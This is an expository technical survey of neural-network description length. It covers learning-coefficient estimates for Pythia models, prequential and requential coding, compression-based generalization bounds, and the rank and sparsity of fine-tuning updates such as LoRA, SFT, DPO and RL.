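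For a network with continuous weights, the share depends on the tolerance. A stricter tolerance makes the model more accurate and the encoded data shorter, but it takes more bits to name the model. With *n* data points the best tolerance is proportional to 1/*n*. An excess loss of that size adds only a fixed amount to the code for the whole dataset, and any further precision costs more than it saves. Putting *ε* = 1/*n* into the volume law gives a share proportional to *n*^(−*λ*), apart from the smaller correction, so the model takes about *λ* log *n* to transmit. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code exists whose length exceeds that of the ideal code by

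*λ* log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a bounded term,

where the ideal code is the one we could use if we knew the true distribution of the data. If the data pin down all *d* parameters, the leading term is (*d*/2) log *n*. Each parameter then needs half a bit more every time the amount of data doubles.

The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Successive words of a text are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each stretch of text that fills the model's context as a single data point. The theorem shows that such a code exists but doesn't provide a practical way to write one down for a real network.

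Their link to ordinary quantization is less formal. Rounding every weight to a grid with spacing *h* means that each grid point stands for a small cell with a volume of about *h*^*d*. To keep the loss within the tolerance, the cell should fit into the low-loss region, so its volume should be no larger than *V*(*ε*). This gives

bits per weight ≈ (*λ*/*d*) · log₂(1/*ε*).

At a tolerance of 0.001, a network whose data determine every parameter needs about 5 bits per weight. If the data determine only a tenth of the parameters, the network needs half a bit per weight on average. But these figures come from comparing volumes alone, and a long, thin region can be too narrow to contain a compact cell of the same volume. Ordinary rounding uses the same spacing in every direction, so it may need considerably more bits than the formula gives.

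### Estimating the LLC of a language model

Nobody can measure the low-loss volume of a network with billions of weights directly, so researchers sample weight settings around the trained one. The usual method is a form of gradient descent with random noise added to every step and a pull back towards the trained weights *w**. If it runs for long enough, it visits each setting *w* with a probability proportional to

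exp(−*nβ* · *L*(*w*) − (*γ*/2) · |*w* − *w**|²),

where *L* is the loss, *nβ* sets how strongly the loss counts and *γ* sets the strength of the pull. The estimate of the LLC is the average loss of the visited settings minus the loss at *w**, multiplied by *nβ*.

If we ignore the pull, the visited settings have a variance of 1/(*nβe*) in a single direction with curvature *e*. Their average excess loss is ½*e* times this variance, or 1/(2*nβ*), and multiplying by *nβ* gives ½, whatever the curvature. A similar calculation gives ¼ for a quartic direction, and a free direction gives 0.

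With the pull included, the curvature no longer cancels. As Ji and colleagues point out, the direction now adds

½ · *e* / (*e* + *γ*/(*nβ*)),

which is half of MacKay's term with *z* = *γ*/(*nβ*). Urdshals and colleagues used *γ* = 300 and *nβ* = 30, so for a parabolic loss and a long enough run they would get half of MacKay's count at *z* = 10. Their runs had only 100 or 200 steps, with four runs per estimate. Even so, one estimate for a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about three and a half hours on a large GPU.

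They compared these estimates with compressibility in Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints (saved copies) from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. To quantize a checkpoint, they clipped its weights to a fixed range and rounded them to evenly spaced values, choosing the range that gave the lowest loss. They then looked for the fewest intervals between these values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5.

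Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed a finer grid, and the relationship was almost linear over a large part of training, with an R² of about 0.98. Other kinds of damage gave similar but less consistent results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, a higher LLC mostly meant that they could remove less, although the curve for the largest model levelled off late in training. Networks with a higher LLC also tolerated less noise when it was proportional to each weight, but noise of the same size for every weight gave no clear pattern. The curves for pruning attention heads were too irregular to compare.

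The straight lines are weaker evidence for the theory than their R² suggests. Each is fitted to checkpoints from a single model's training, with some checkpoints left out. Both the LLC and the required number of intervals generally rise during training, and plotting the number of intervals against the training step gives curves of much the same shape, so almost anything that grows steadily during training might fit as well. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, but the fits use the number of intervals itself.

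The large tolerance is also a problem. Urdshals and colleagues report that other tolerances gave similar shapes, but the theory describes what happens as the tolerance approaches zero. At *ε* = 0.5, log₂(1/*ε*) is only 1, so there is no reason to expect the leading term to outweigh the terms the formula omits.

### How far the samples stray

An LLC estimate describes the trained solution only if the samples stay near it. Ji and colleagues checked this in Pythia-1B, on a task where the model predicts the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. They defined a region around the trained weights where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. One of the conditions is that its accuracy changes by at most two percentage points.

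Standard sampling, with the settings of a widely used software package, ended outside this region in every run. The weights finished about three or seven times their typical size from where they started, depending on the step size. With the smaller step size, nearly all of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. The sampler had in effect fine-tuned the model on the test strings and pushed the loss below its starting value.

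In an earlier sweep where the loss had less influence, sampling the weights of the whole model raised its average loss on closing brackets from 1.38 nats to 10.56. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so the sampled networks had lost almost all of their ability. Ji and colleagues could keep the samples inside the region by making the pull extremely strong, but then the samples depended only on the pull and not on the loss.

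Yet the estimates from that sweep still rose as the model learned to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket, even after corrections for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. An estimate can therefore track learning without measuring the LLC. Urdshals and colleagues used different settings and a different sampler, which adapts the step size to each weight, so their samples may have stayed closer. But a good fit across checkpoints doesn't show whether they did.

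Ji and colleagues then restricted the samples to the region where the model's predictions are preserved and measured each of its 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) separately. The loss in this region was almost perfectly parabolic. In a subset of 33 components, the fourth-order correction made up only about 0.03% of the estimate for a typical component, even at a setting where many directions counted. Within this region, the LLC estimate is therefore largely the same quantity as half of MacKay's count.

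It also depends on *z* in the same way, because the spectrum of Pythia-1B has no gap like the one in Sagun and colleagues' small classifiers. Over part of the range, each tenfold reduction in *z* raised the count roughly fourfold, with no sign of levelling off. The components of this model therefore have no single effective parameter count that holds for every reasonable choice of *z*.

The count can also barely change when part of a network takes on a larger role in a computation. Using interventions alone, Ji and colleagues had identified 26 components that carry out the bracket matching. As these components became more important to the predictions, their counts hardly rose. According to the study, their influence grew along directions that the data already constrained, so the curvature there increased without adding new directions. This result comes from one model and one artificial task.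 On brackets in natural text, a related estimate agreed much less well with the components' importance.

### What the numbers can be used for

Urdshals and colleagues report LLC estimates in the hundreds for all of their models, and they call such values unrealistic for large networks. With an LLC of 500 and a tolerance of 0.001, the formula would give a description length of about 5,000 bits for the whole network, which is enough for only seven of the random strings that Morris and colleagues had their networks memorise. Sampling gives accurate values for deep linear networks, whose true LLC is known, but nobody knows the true value for a large transformer.

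The settings alone can greatly change the result. Ji and colleagues got a joint estimate of 3.9 for the eight first-layer heads, which have 16.8 million parameters in total. Taken literally, that means fewer than eight effective parameters. But at that setting, cutting *z* tenfold would raise a typical component's estimate almost ninefold.

The estimates are most useful for comparing checkpoints of one model under identical settings. A rise suggests that the loss has become more sensitive to the weights, provided the samples stay near the solution. Comparing models of different sizes is riskier. Urdshals and colleagues had to use step sizes from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest, and they compare only checkpoints of the same model.

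Subtracting an effective count from the nominal one doesn't give the amount of spare capacity either, because weak constraints add up. A billion directions, each with a curvature of one millionth, together add only about 100 to MacKay's count at *z* = 10, so subtraction would leave nearly all of them counted as spare. Yet moving the weights by 0.1 along all of them at once would raise the loss by 5 nats.

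## How short a description does a trained network have?

A network's description length is the number of bits needed to rebuild the network, or to build one good enough to replace it. The LLC predicts such a length in theory but doesn't provide a code that achieves it. For real networks, researchers have calculated the length of codes that transmit the weights, the training data, or a record of choices made during training. These lengths can differ by a factor of a thousand or more for the same network.

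### Coding the weights

The most direct description of a network is a compressed file of its weights. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) compressed LeNet-5 this way. The network has 431,000 parameters and classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They pruned all but 1.5% of the weights, rounded the rest to 16 possible values, and stored these values and the positions of the remaining weights. The file came to 8.1 KiB (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes). At 4 bits each, the roughly 6,500 remaining weights take up about 3.2 KiB, so most of the file records their positions.

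Even this file stores the weights more precisely than necessary. When Zhou and colleagues added a little random noise to the surviving weights, the network classified digits almost as well as before. They then subtracted the bits used only to pick out one of these nearly equivalent settings, which reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB.

The trouble with weight codes is that their length depends mainly on the size of the network. Good methods can round a language model's weights to about 4 bits each with little harm, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes. But the model's random starting weights would take up the same space at 4 bits each, even though the training program could reproduce them exactly from the seed of its random-number generator. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on a few examples hardly changes this. A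 short message containing the seed and the examples would still be enough to reproduce the weights with the same program, but the weight code would still take up about 4 gigabytes.

What a network has learned somewhat affects how far its weights can be compressed. Zhou and colleagues trained 56-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with different shares of the labels replaced by random ones. They could prune half the weights of every network with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. Past that, accuracy fell faster for the networks with more random labels. They also proved that a training procedure that tends to overfit can't produce networks with short descriptions on average, because an overfitted network carries information about which examples it trained on.

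Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared the number of bits needed to encode a network's weights with the number needed to encode its training labels. Without a model, sending the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to a receiver who already has the images takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. The weights of a good classifier take more than 428 million bits at 32 bits each. Even after compression with a published method, they take over 14 million bits, more than 80 times as many as the labels.

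### Coding the training data

Blier and Ollivier found a much shorter code by not sending the weights. In a prequential code, the sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network and agree on every detail of the training procedure, including the random seed. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the untrained network's probabilities. After the receiver decodes it, both sides train their copies on that batch, which keeps the copies identical. The sender then encodes the second batch with the improved network, and the process repeats until all the data is sent. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained network.

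Encoding each batch takes as many bits as the network's loss on it just before training on it, so the total is the area under the training loss curve. Suppose a language model is trained on four blocks of 1,000 tokens each, and its loss just before training on each block is 5, 4, 3.5 and 3.2 bits per token, respectively. After the last block, encoding the same text with the trained model takes an average of 3.1 bits per token.

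| Block | Loss on arrival (bits per token) | Bits sent | Bits under the final model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5,000 | 3,100 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4,000 | 3,100 | 900 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3,500 | 3,100 | 400 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3,200 | 3,100 | 100 |
| Total | | 15,700 | 12,400 | 3,300 |

A network with many parameters can still have a short description. For the CIFAR-10 labels, Blier and Ollivier's best prequential code took 45,300 bits, about a quarter of the 166,000 needed without a model, and the network it produced classified 93% of new images correctly. For MNIST, it took 4,100 bits instead of 199,000. These totals cover both the labels and the network. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that a strict count must also include the length of the training program.

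The code still wastes bits early on, when a large network has seen little data and can do worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10, one network's predictions were better than guessing after 1,000 images, but it took 5,000 images to make up for the bits it had wasted. Blier and Ollivier reduced this waste by switching between models as the data came in.

### How much of the code describes the model?

A prequential code transmits the data along with the model, but we want the length of the model alone. In the example, the whole message takes 15,700 bits. Someone who already had the final model could encode the text in 12,400, so the remaining 3,300 bits are a natural estimate of the model's length. By this measure, a simple model is one that a network learns quickly, because the loss soon reaches its final level, leaving little area between the loss curve and that level.

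Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether this remainder predicts what networks learn. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, using images that also carried other clues to the answer, such as the digit's color. If a rule takes *L* bits to describe and leaves *c* bits of uncertainty per label, describing the rule and the labels of *N* images takes *L* + *cN* bits. For example, if the color rule has *L* = 100 and *c* = 0.8, and the shape rule has *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 0.5, the color rule gives the smaller total below 3,000 images and the shape rule gives the smaller total above that. Marty and colleagues estimated *L* from prequential codes and calculated the dataset sizes at which such crossovers should occur. Across their experiments, these predictions had a correlation of 0.976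 with the sizes at which trained networks switched from one clue to another.

The remainder is still only a heuristic, because the receiver can't rebuild the model from a 3,300-bit message and needs all 15,700 bits. The subtraction also assumes that 12,400 bits is the shortest code for the text once the model is known. If a better code used a pattern that the model missed and needed only 10,000 bits, the same subtraction would attribute 5,700 bits to the model. Both totals are upper limits, so their difference may be too high or too low.

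Yang, Shi and colleagues proved a theorem in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026) that partly justifies the subtraction. They call the remainder the prequential regret. Training a network many times on the same inputs, with new labels drawn from the same source each time, would produce some final weights more often than others. An ideal codebook would give the more common weights shorter codes. The theorem states that the average regret is at least the average code length of the trained weights in this codebook. If training also involves chance, such as a random order of examples, the bound counts only the information that the weights carry about the labels.

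The theorem requires the trained network to give its training labels at least as much probability as someone who knew the final weights and the training procedure could. Yang and colleagues expect this condition to hold when a network fits its labels almost perfectly but many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It fails for networks that underfit and for networks that memorise so strongly that the weights reveal the labels. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network, and a language model that still needs 3.1 bits per token for its training text is far from a perfect fit. Even where the condition holds, the result concerns an average over many possible datasets, and nobody can write down the codebook, so the result doesn't provide an actual 3,300-bit message.

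Yang and colleagues also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. The regret had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the gap between performance on new images and on training images. Three badly underfitted networks even had negative regret, which can't be a limit on any length. The high correlation is less surprising than it looks. The prequential code uses the loss on each block before the network has trained on it, and the regret subtracts the loss on the same images after training, so it partly measures the gap itself. (The excess description length, from *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), subtracts the loss on new data instead and will be useful for fine-tuning.)

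For language models, the remainder is often too large to be informative. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, calculated it for Pythia models at about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. It grew roughly as

600,000 · √*N*,

where *N* is the number of parameters. This comes to about 19 bits per parameter for a model with a billion parameters, which is more than the 16 bits each weight usually occupies. The estimate drops below that of a 4-bit weight code only at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

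The slow growth follows from the shape of the loss curve. If the loss after *D* tokens is a constant plus *B*/*D*^*β*, the area above the final loss is approximately

*B* · *β*/(1 − *β*) · *D*^(1−*β*).

With *β* = 0.37, ten times as much data gives only about 4.3 times as many bits. At the compute-optimal ratio, the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, so the estimated number of bits per parameter falls as models get larger.

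### Requential coding

A prequential code has to reproduce the training text word for word. Suppose a model has learned everything there is to learn about a source whose tokens each still carry 3 bits of randomness. Training it on a billion more tokens adds 3 billion bits to the code, though the model learns nothing more. Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, avoids these extra bits because the receiver needs only some text that trains the network about as well as the original.

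The method uses two networks, a teacher and a student. The sender trains the teacher on real text. Both sides start with the same untrained student and the same random seed, so at each step they can use the student to generate the same numbered list of candidate texts. The sender accepts one candidate, using a rule that makes the accepted text a random sample from the teacher's distribution, and transmits its number. The receiver regenerates that candidate, and both sides train their copies of the student on it. At the end, the receiver has exactly the same student as the sender, without having seen the teacher or any real text. The engineers with the ten-label network used a simple version of this method when they sent only the number of the first random draw that worked.

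Selection can make the student's samples follow the teacher's distribution. For example, suppose the student gives the tokens A and B a probability of 1/2 each, while the teacher gives A 3/4 and B 1/4. The sender goes down the list, accepting every A and accepting each B with probability 1/3. On average, it accepts three As for every B, which matches the teacher's probabilities.

The number of the accepted candidate is short if the two networks nearly agree. A text that the teacher considers 2^*k* times as probable as the student does will typically be about number 2^*k* on the list, and it takes about *k* bits to write down a number of that size. Averaged over the teacher's texts, *k* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student,

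KL(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) · log₂ (*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)),

where *Q* is the teacher's distribution and *P* the student's. In the example this is 0.75 · log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 · log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits. Sending one of the teacher's tokens with an ordinary code based on the student's probabilities would take 1 bit. If teacher and student agree completely, the divergence is zero, however unpredictable the text is.

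Each message also has a small overhead. Qiu and colleagues prove that a message's expected length is at most KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits, where KL is the divergence for everything the message covers. With one token per message, the overhead would far exceed the 0.19 bits, so they code a whole batch in each message, about half a million tokens in their main comparison. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which used the method earlier, shows that the total length is approximately the area between the student's and the teacher's loss curves on real data, whereas the length of a prequential code is the whole area under a loss curve.

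A good teacher predicts better than the student, but similarly enough to keep the divergence small. Qiu and colleagues give the teacher the same architecture and starting weights as the student. They also average the teacher's weights over recent steps, so that random fluctuations don't lengthen the description. From time to time, they pause the student, reset the teacher to a copy of the student, and train this copy on real text until it regains the old teacher's loss. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was.

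Sending a model this way is infeasible with batches of this size. If the student and teacher differ by 0.05 bits per token, a batch of 500,000 tokens has a divergence of 25,000 bits, and the sender would have to search through about 2^25,000 candidates. But finding the code's length only requires training the student on samples taken directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The reported lengths are therefore for codes that the theory guarantees exist, and nobody has written one out for a large model.

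### How short the codes are

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on transformers with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens. They used three datasets: web text split into words and word pieces, web text split into single characters, and small greyscale images read pixel by pixel. On all three, the requential code was ten to a hundred times shorter per token than the prequential code. It also took up less than 4 bits per parameter, and far less for the characters and images. The prequential code was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights.

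For language models trained at the compute-optimal ratio, the code came to about 1 bit per parameter, less than a third of the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues' networks could memorise. The difference isn't necessarily free space, because a network with a short description can still depend on every weight. When Qiu and colleagues excluded the smallest models, the code's length per parameter fell steadily as the models grew.

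Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. They compared the lengths of the models' codes at the point where each model's loss reached the final loss of the smallest one. The result held on web text, for models of up to a billion parameters, and on characters and images, for models with 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Large models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss after fewer steps and with fewer corrections from the teacher. A code that uses at least 1 bit for every weight could not show this, because its length has to grow with the model.

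The same thing happened with groups of one, two, four or eight models, each with 77 million parameters, whose predictions were averaged. A larger group reached a given loss with a shorter code, despite having more parameters in total. All the models in a group trained on the same generated text, so a single series of messages was enough to rebuild the whole group, and their average followed the teacher more closely than a single model did.

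Part of this advantage comes from computation. To decode the message, the receiver has to train the student again, and a larger student takes more computation per token to train. Qiu and colleagues think small models might compress better too if the code could use more computation, for example by having a larger model encode their training data. The comparison also holds the loss fixed. A large model trained to its own, lower final loss can have a longer code than a small one.

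The length of a model's code also depends on its training data. After a single pass through 5 billion tokens, models trained on random or endlessly repeating strings had very short codes, those trained on images had longer ones, and those trained on text had the longest. Random strings led to short codes because a model can't learn to predict new random tokens, and one pass gives it little chance to memorise the ones it has seen. Morris and colleagues filled their networks with random strings by repeating the data hundreds or thousands of times.

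The code describes the student, which has learned only from text generated during coding. The student is an imitation of a model trained in the ordinary way, and the two may differ in ways that the average loss doesn't show. The length of the code doesn't account for anything the original model can do that the student didn't learn.

The code also never gets shorter during training. If a student learns a list of phone numbers in the first week and has forgotten it by the last, the messages that taught it the numbers still count towards the total. After long training, the code length is therefore closer to a measure of everything the student has ever learned than of what its weights now hold. Qiu and colleagues leave open how to subtract the forgotten information.

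### From a short code to a bound on test error

A short description also limits how badly a network can do on new data. Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, the *n* training examples are independent, and a code fixed in advance describes the network in *L* bits. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*,

test loss ≤ training loss + √((*L* · ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*n*)).

The reason is that only a few networks have short codes. For any one network chosen before we see the data, the probability that its training loss is more than *t* below its true loss is at most exp(−2*nt*²). There are at most 2^*L* networks with codes of length *L*, so the probability that the data flatter any of them by more than *t* is at most 2^*L* · exp(−2*nt*²). Setting this equal to *δ* and solving for *t* gives the square root above. (Covering all code lengths at once takes a slightly more careful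 version of the same argument.)

For a network with a code of a million bits and 100 million training examples, the term with *δ* is negligible and the gap is at most √(693,000 / 200,000,000), or about 0.06. If our only code stored 100 million parameters at 4 bits each, *L* would be 400 million and the bound on the gap would be 1.18, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. A bound is called vacuous if it is no better than what we could say about random guessing.

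For a long time, the generalization bounds for realistic networks were all vacuous. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) observed that noise added at one layer of a trained network fades as it passes through later layers. This let them replace each weight matrix with a cruder one, built from shared random matrices and a short list of coefficients. In a 19-layer image classifier, their theory reduced several later layers to about 1–3% of their parameters but didn't shrink some earlier layers at all. The resulting bound was many orders of magnitude better than previous ones of its kind, but it was still vacuous and applied only to the compressed network. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization*.

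Zhou and colleagues then got the first informative bound for ImageNet, a task with 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes. They compressed a small network to an effective size of 350 KiB and proved that its error on new images was below 96.5%. This bound was informative because guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, but it was very loose, since the network's training error was about 35%. They also proved an error below 46% for MNIST. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) lowered the MNIST bound to 11.55% by reducing the compressed size to 0.38 KB, but its ImageNet bound was still 94.1%.

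Language models pose another problem because the tokens in a document aren't independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds for them by treating whole documents as the examples. A model may have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so this required such extreme compression that the compressed models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) used individual tokens as the examples instead, so milder compression was enough to give informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

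A token-level bound gives a weaker guarantee, however. It covers how well the model would predict the next token if we redrew that token in each context from the training text. It doesn't guarantee that the model does well on entirely new documents.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound. Apart from any loss due to rounding the weights, it limits the gap to

*C* · ln *V* + (*Σ* + √2) · √*C*,

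where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *Σ* measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and *C* is essentially the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. In a typical case with 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, they put the total, including rounding, at about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss itself is around 2 nats, and the bound would become vacuous at about 11. In their experiments they used 4-bit weights. At a fixed number of bits and tokens per parameter, *C* stays the same however large the model is, so only the smaller terms improved with scale.

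A requential code makes *C* smaller. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 20 tokens per parameter, *C* · ln *V* and √(2*C*) add up to about 2 nats for a 4-bit code and about 0.64 for a code of 1 bit per parameter. Qiu and colleagues' bounds for compute-optimal models of up to a billion parameters were better than those for a hypothetical 4-bit code that does no harm to the model. They also improved as the models grew. In the character-level experiment, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.26 nats for the 247-million-parameter model. These bounds apply to the student, whereas the 4-bit bounds apply to a model trained in the ordinary way.

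Qiu and colleagues also trained a model on the same 100 million tokens many times. The training loss kept falling, but the code grew so fast that the bound was best after about one pass. They interpret this as the model gradually memorising its data. The code's growth alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because the code would also grow if the model kept replacing old information with new.

### Why a code length is only an upper limit

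A valid code of a million bits proves that a million bits are enough, but not that they are necessary, because someone may find a shorter code. CIFAR-10 classifiers seemed to need 14 million bits until Blier and Ollivier described an equally accurate one, together with the labels, in 45,300 bits.

Suppose a program uses a secret 128-bit key to generate a million yes/no labels that look like coin tosses. A network that memorises them appears to store a million bits. A prequential code would need about a million bits for the labels, because each new one looks unpredictable. The final network would need almost no bits to encode the same labels, so the method would attribute about a million bits to the model. Yet anyone with the program, the key, the inputs and the training procedure could regenerate the labels and reproduce the network exactly. No general method can rule out a short hidden description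 of this kind.

Blier and Ollivier give a simple counting proof that almost every list of truly random labels, such as coin tosses, has no code much shorter than the list itself. Experiments with random data can therefore put a lower bound on the number of bits a network has stored. For a network trained on ordinary text, nobody knows how much of this kind of randomness the weights have to preserve, so a description of 1 bit per parameter may still be far longer than the task requires.

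## How low is the rank of a fine-tuning update?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. The weight update is the difference between the weights after and before fine-tuning, and anyone who has the original model can use it to rebuild the fine-tuned one. For a model with 8 billion weights, the update also consists of 8 billion numbers. But most of these numbers are entries in matrices, and if those matrices have low rank, far fewer numbers are enough to specify them.

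### Rank and singular values

A matrix has rank 1 if all its rows are multiples of a single row. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because its second row is twice its first. It equals the column (1, 2) times the row (1, 2). In general, the rank is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to the matrix. It can't exceed the number of rows or the number of columns.

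If we change the 4 to 4.01, the second row is no longer a multiple of the first and the rank jumps to 2, although the matrix does almost the same thing as before. Singular values show how little has changed. Every matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces,

*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

where the vectors *uᵢ* have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors *vᵢ*. Each piece measures how far an input points along *vᵢ*, multiplies the result by the singular value *σᵢ* and outputs it along *uᵢ*. The square of a singular value is the energy of its direction, and all the energies add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

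The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero. The altered matrix has singular values 5.008 and 0.002, so its exact rank is 2. Its effective rank, which gives weak directions little or no weight, is about 1. A weight update also has a sufficient rank, the lowest rank that still gives the model the performance we want. These three ranks can be very different for the same update.

### Training a few hundred numbers

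Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, tested how few numbers training has to adjust. They froze a network's starting weights *θ*₀ and set

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *Pz*,

where *z* is a list of *d* trainable numbers and *P* is a fixed random matrix. Gradient descent changes only *z*, so the weights stay in a random *d*-dimensional slice of weight space. Li and colleagues raised *d* until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and called this value the intrinsic dimension. For a network with 199,210 weights that classifies MNIST digits, it was about 750.

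Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020) applied the method to fine-tuning in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, with pretrained weights as *θ*₀. One task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For RoBERTa, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, training only 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on this task. The pretrained weights supply most of the ability, and 90% is easier to reach than it sounds. About two-thirds of the sentence pairs in the dataset do mean the same thing, so a model that always answers yes already reaches about three-quarters of full fine-tuning's performance.

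A low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply a low-rank update. The 200 directions are random, so a step along any one of them normally adds a full-rank matrix to every weight matrix.

LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, restricts the rank itself. It freezes a weight matrix *W*₀ and adds a trainable product:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*) · *BA*.

If *W*₀ has *m* rows and *n* columns, *B* is *m* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *n*, so the update has a rank of at most *r*. The constant *α* sets its scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and *r* = 8, the two factors have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of 1 or 2 could be enough even in GPT-3, whose matrices have ranks of up to 12,288. (Reinforcement learning has since worked with as few as 13 trainable numbers in the whole model.)

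### What training does without a limit

Ordinary fine-tuning produces higher-rank updates. Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, fine-tuned all the weights of language models on code and mathematics and counted the directions needed to capture 90% of each update's energy. The counts were 10 to 100 times the usual rank of a LoRA adapter. At its usual ranks, LoRA learned substantially less than full fine-tuning. The researchers also found that the singular values of a fine-tuned matrix look like those of the pretrained matrix with faint random noise added.

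But the update itself is not noise. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) compared five measures of rank on updates to a model with 500 million parameters. One update came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, and another from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favor the better answer in each pair. The table gives each measure as a percentage of the highest possible rank, averaged over the model's matrices.

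| Measure | SFT update | DPO update | Pretrained weights | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 96.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 81.0% | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| Directions that hold 90% of the energy | 54.1% | 53.6% | 59.0% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 29.5% | 53.7% | 75.4% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 5.3% | 17.8% | 43.6% |

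The entropy effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares of their sum. The participation ratio is the squared sum of the energies divided by the sum of their squares, and the stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction. Measures lower in the table depend more on the strongest directions. By entropy effective rank, the SFT update is nearly full-rank and almost indistinguishable from noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. An average SFT matrix has 4.2% of its energy in its strongest direction, compared with 0.6% for noise, and a long tail of weak directions holds most of the rest.

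This shape is weak evidence of what the model learned. In Altaf's experiments, instruction data gave about the same concentration as Wikipedia text or code, and text with its words in random order gave the most concentrated update. DPO produced the same shape when half the preference labels were swapped at random. Two released checkpoints turned out to be unrelated, yet the difference between them had a stable rank close to that of a real fine-tuning update.

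### Sparse updates and rounding

Reinforcement learning (RL) has a model generate its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after RL, counting preference methods such as DPO as RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left 6–15% unchanged. When they repeated two of the training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the models scored at least as well as the originals and ended up with nearly the same weights.

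Yet the ranks of the updates were 99.2–99.8% of the maximum. A matrix can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, the copying matrix from the first section has only 1,000 nonzero entries out of a million, but no matrix of lower rank can do the same copying.

Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 to a weight of that size is rounded away. Training programs often keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes can add up over many steps. According to *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), only 0.4–0.5% of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's bf16 weights changed at each RL step.

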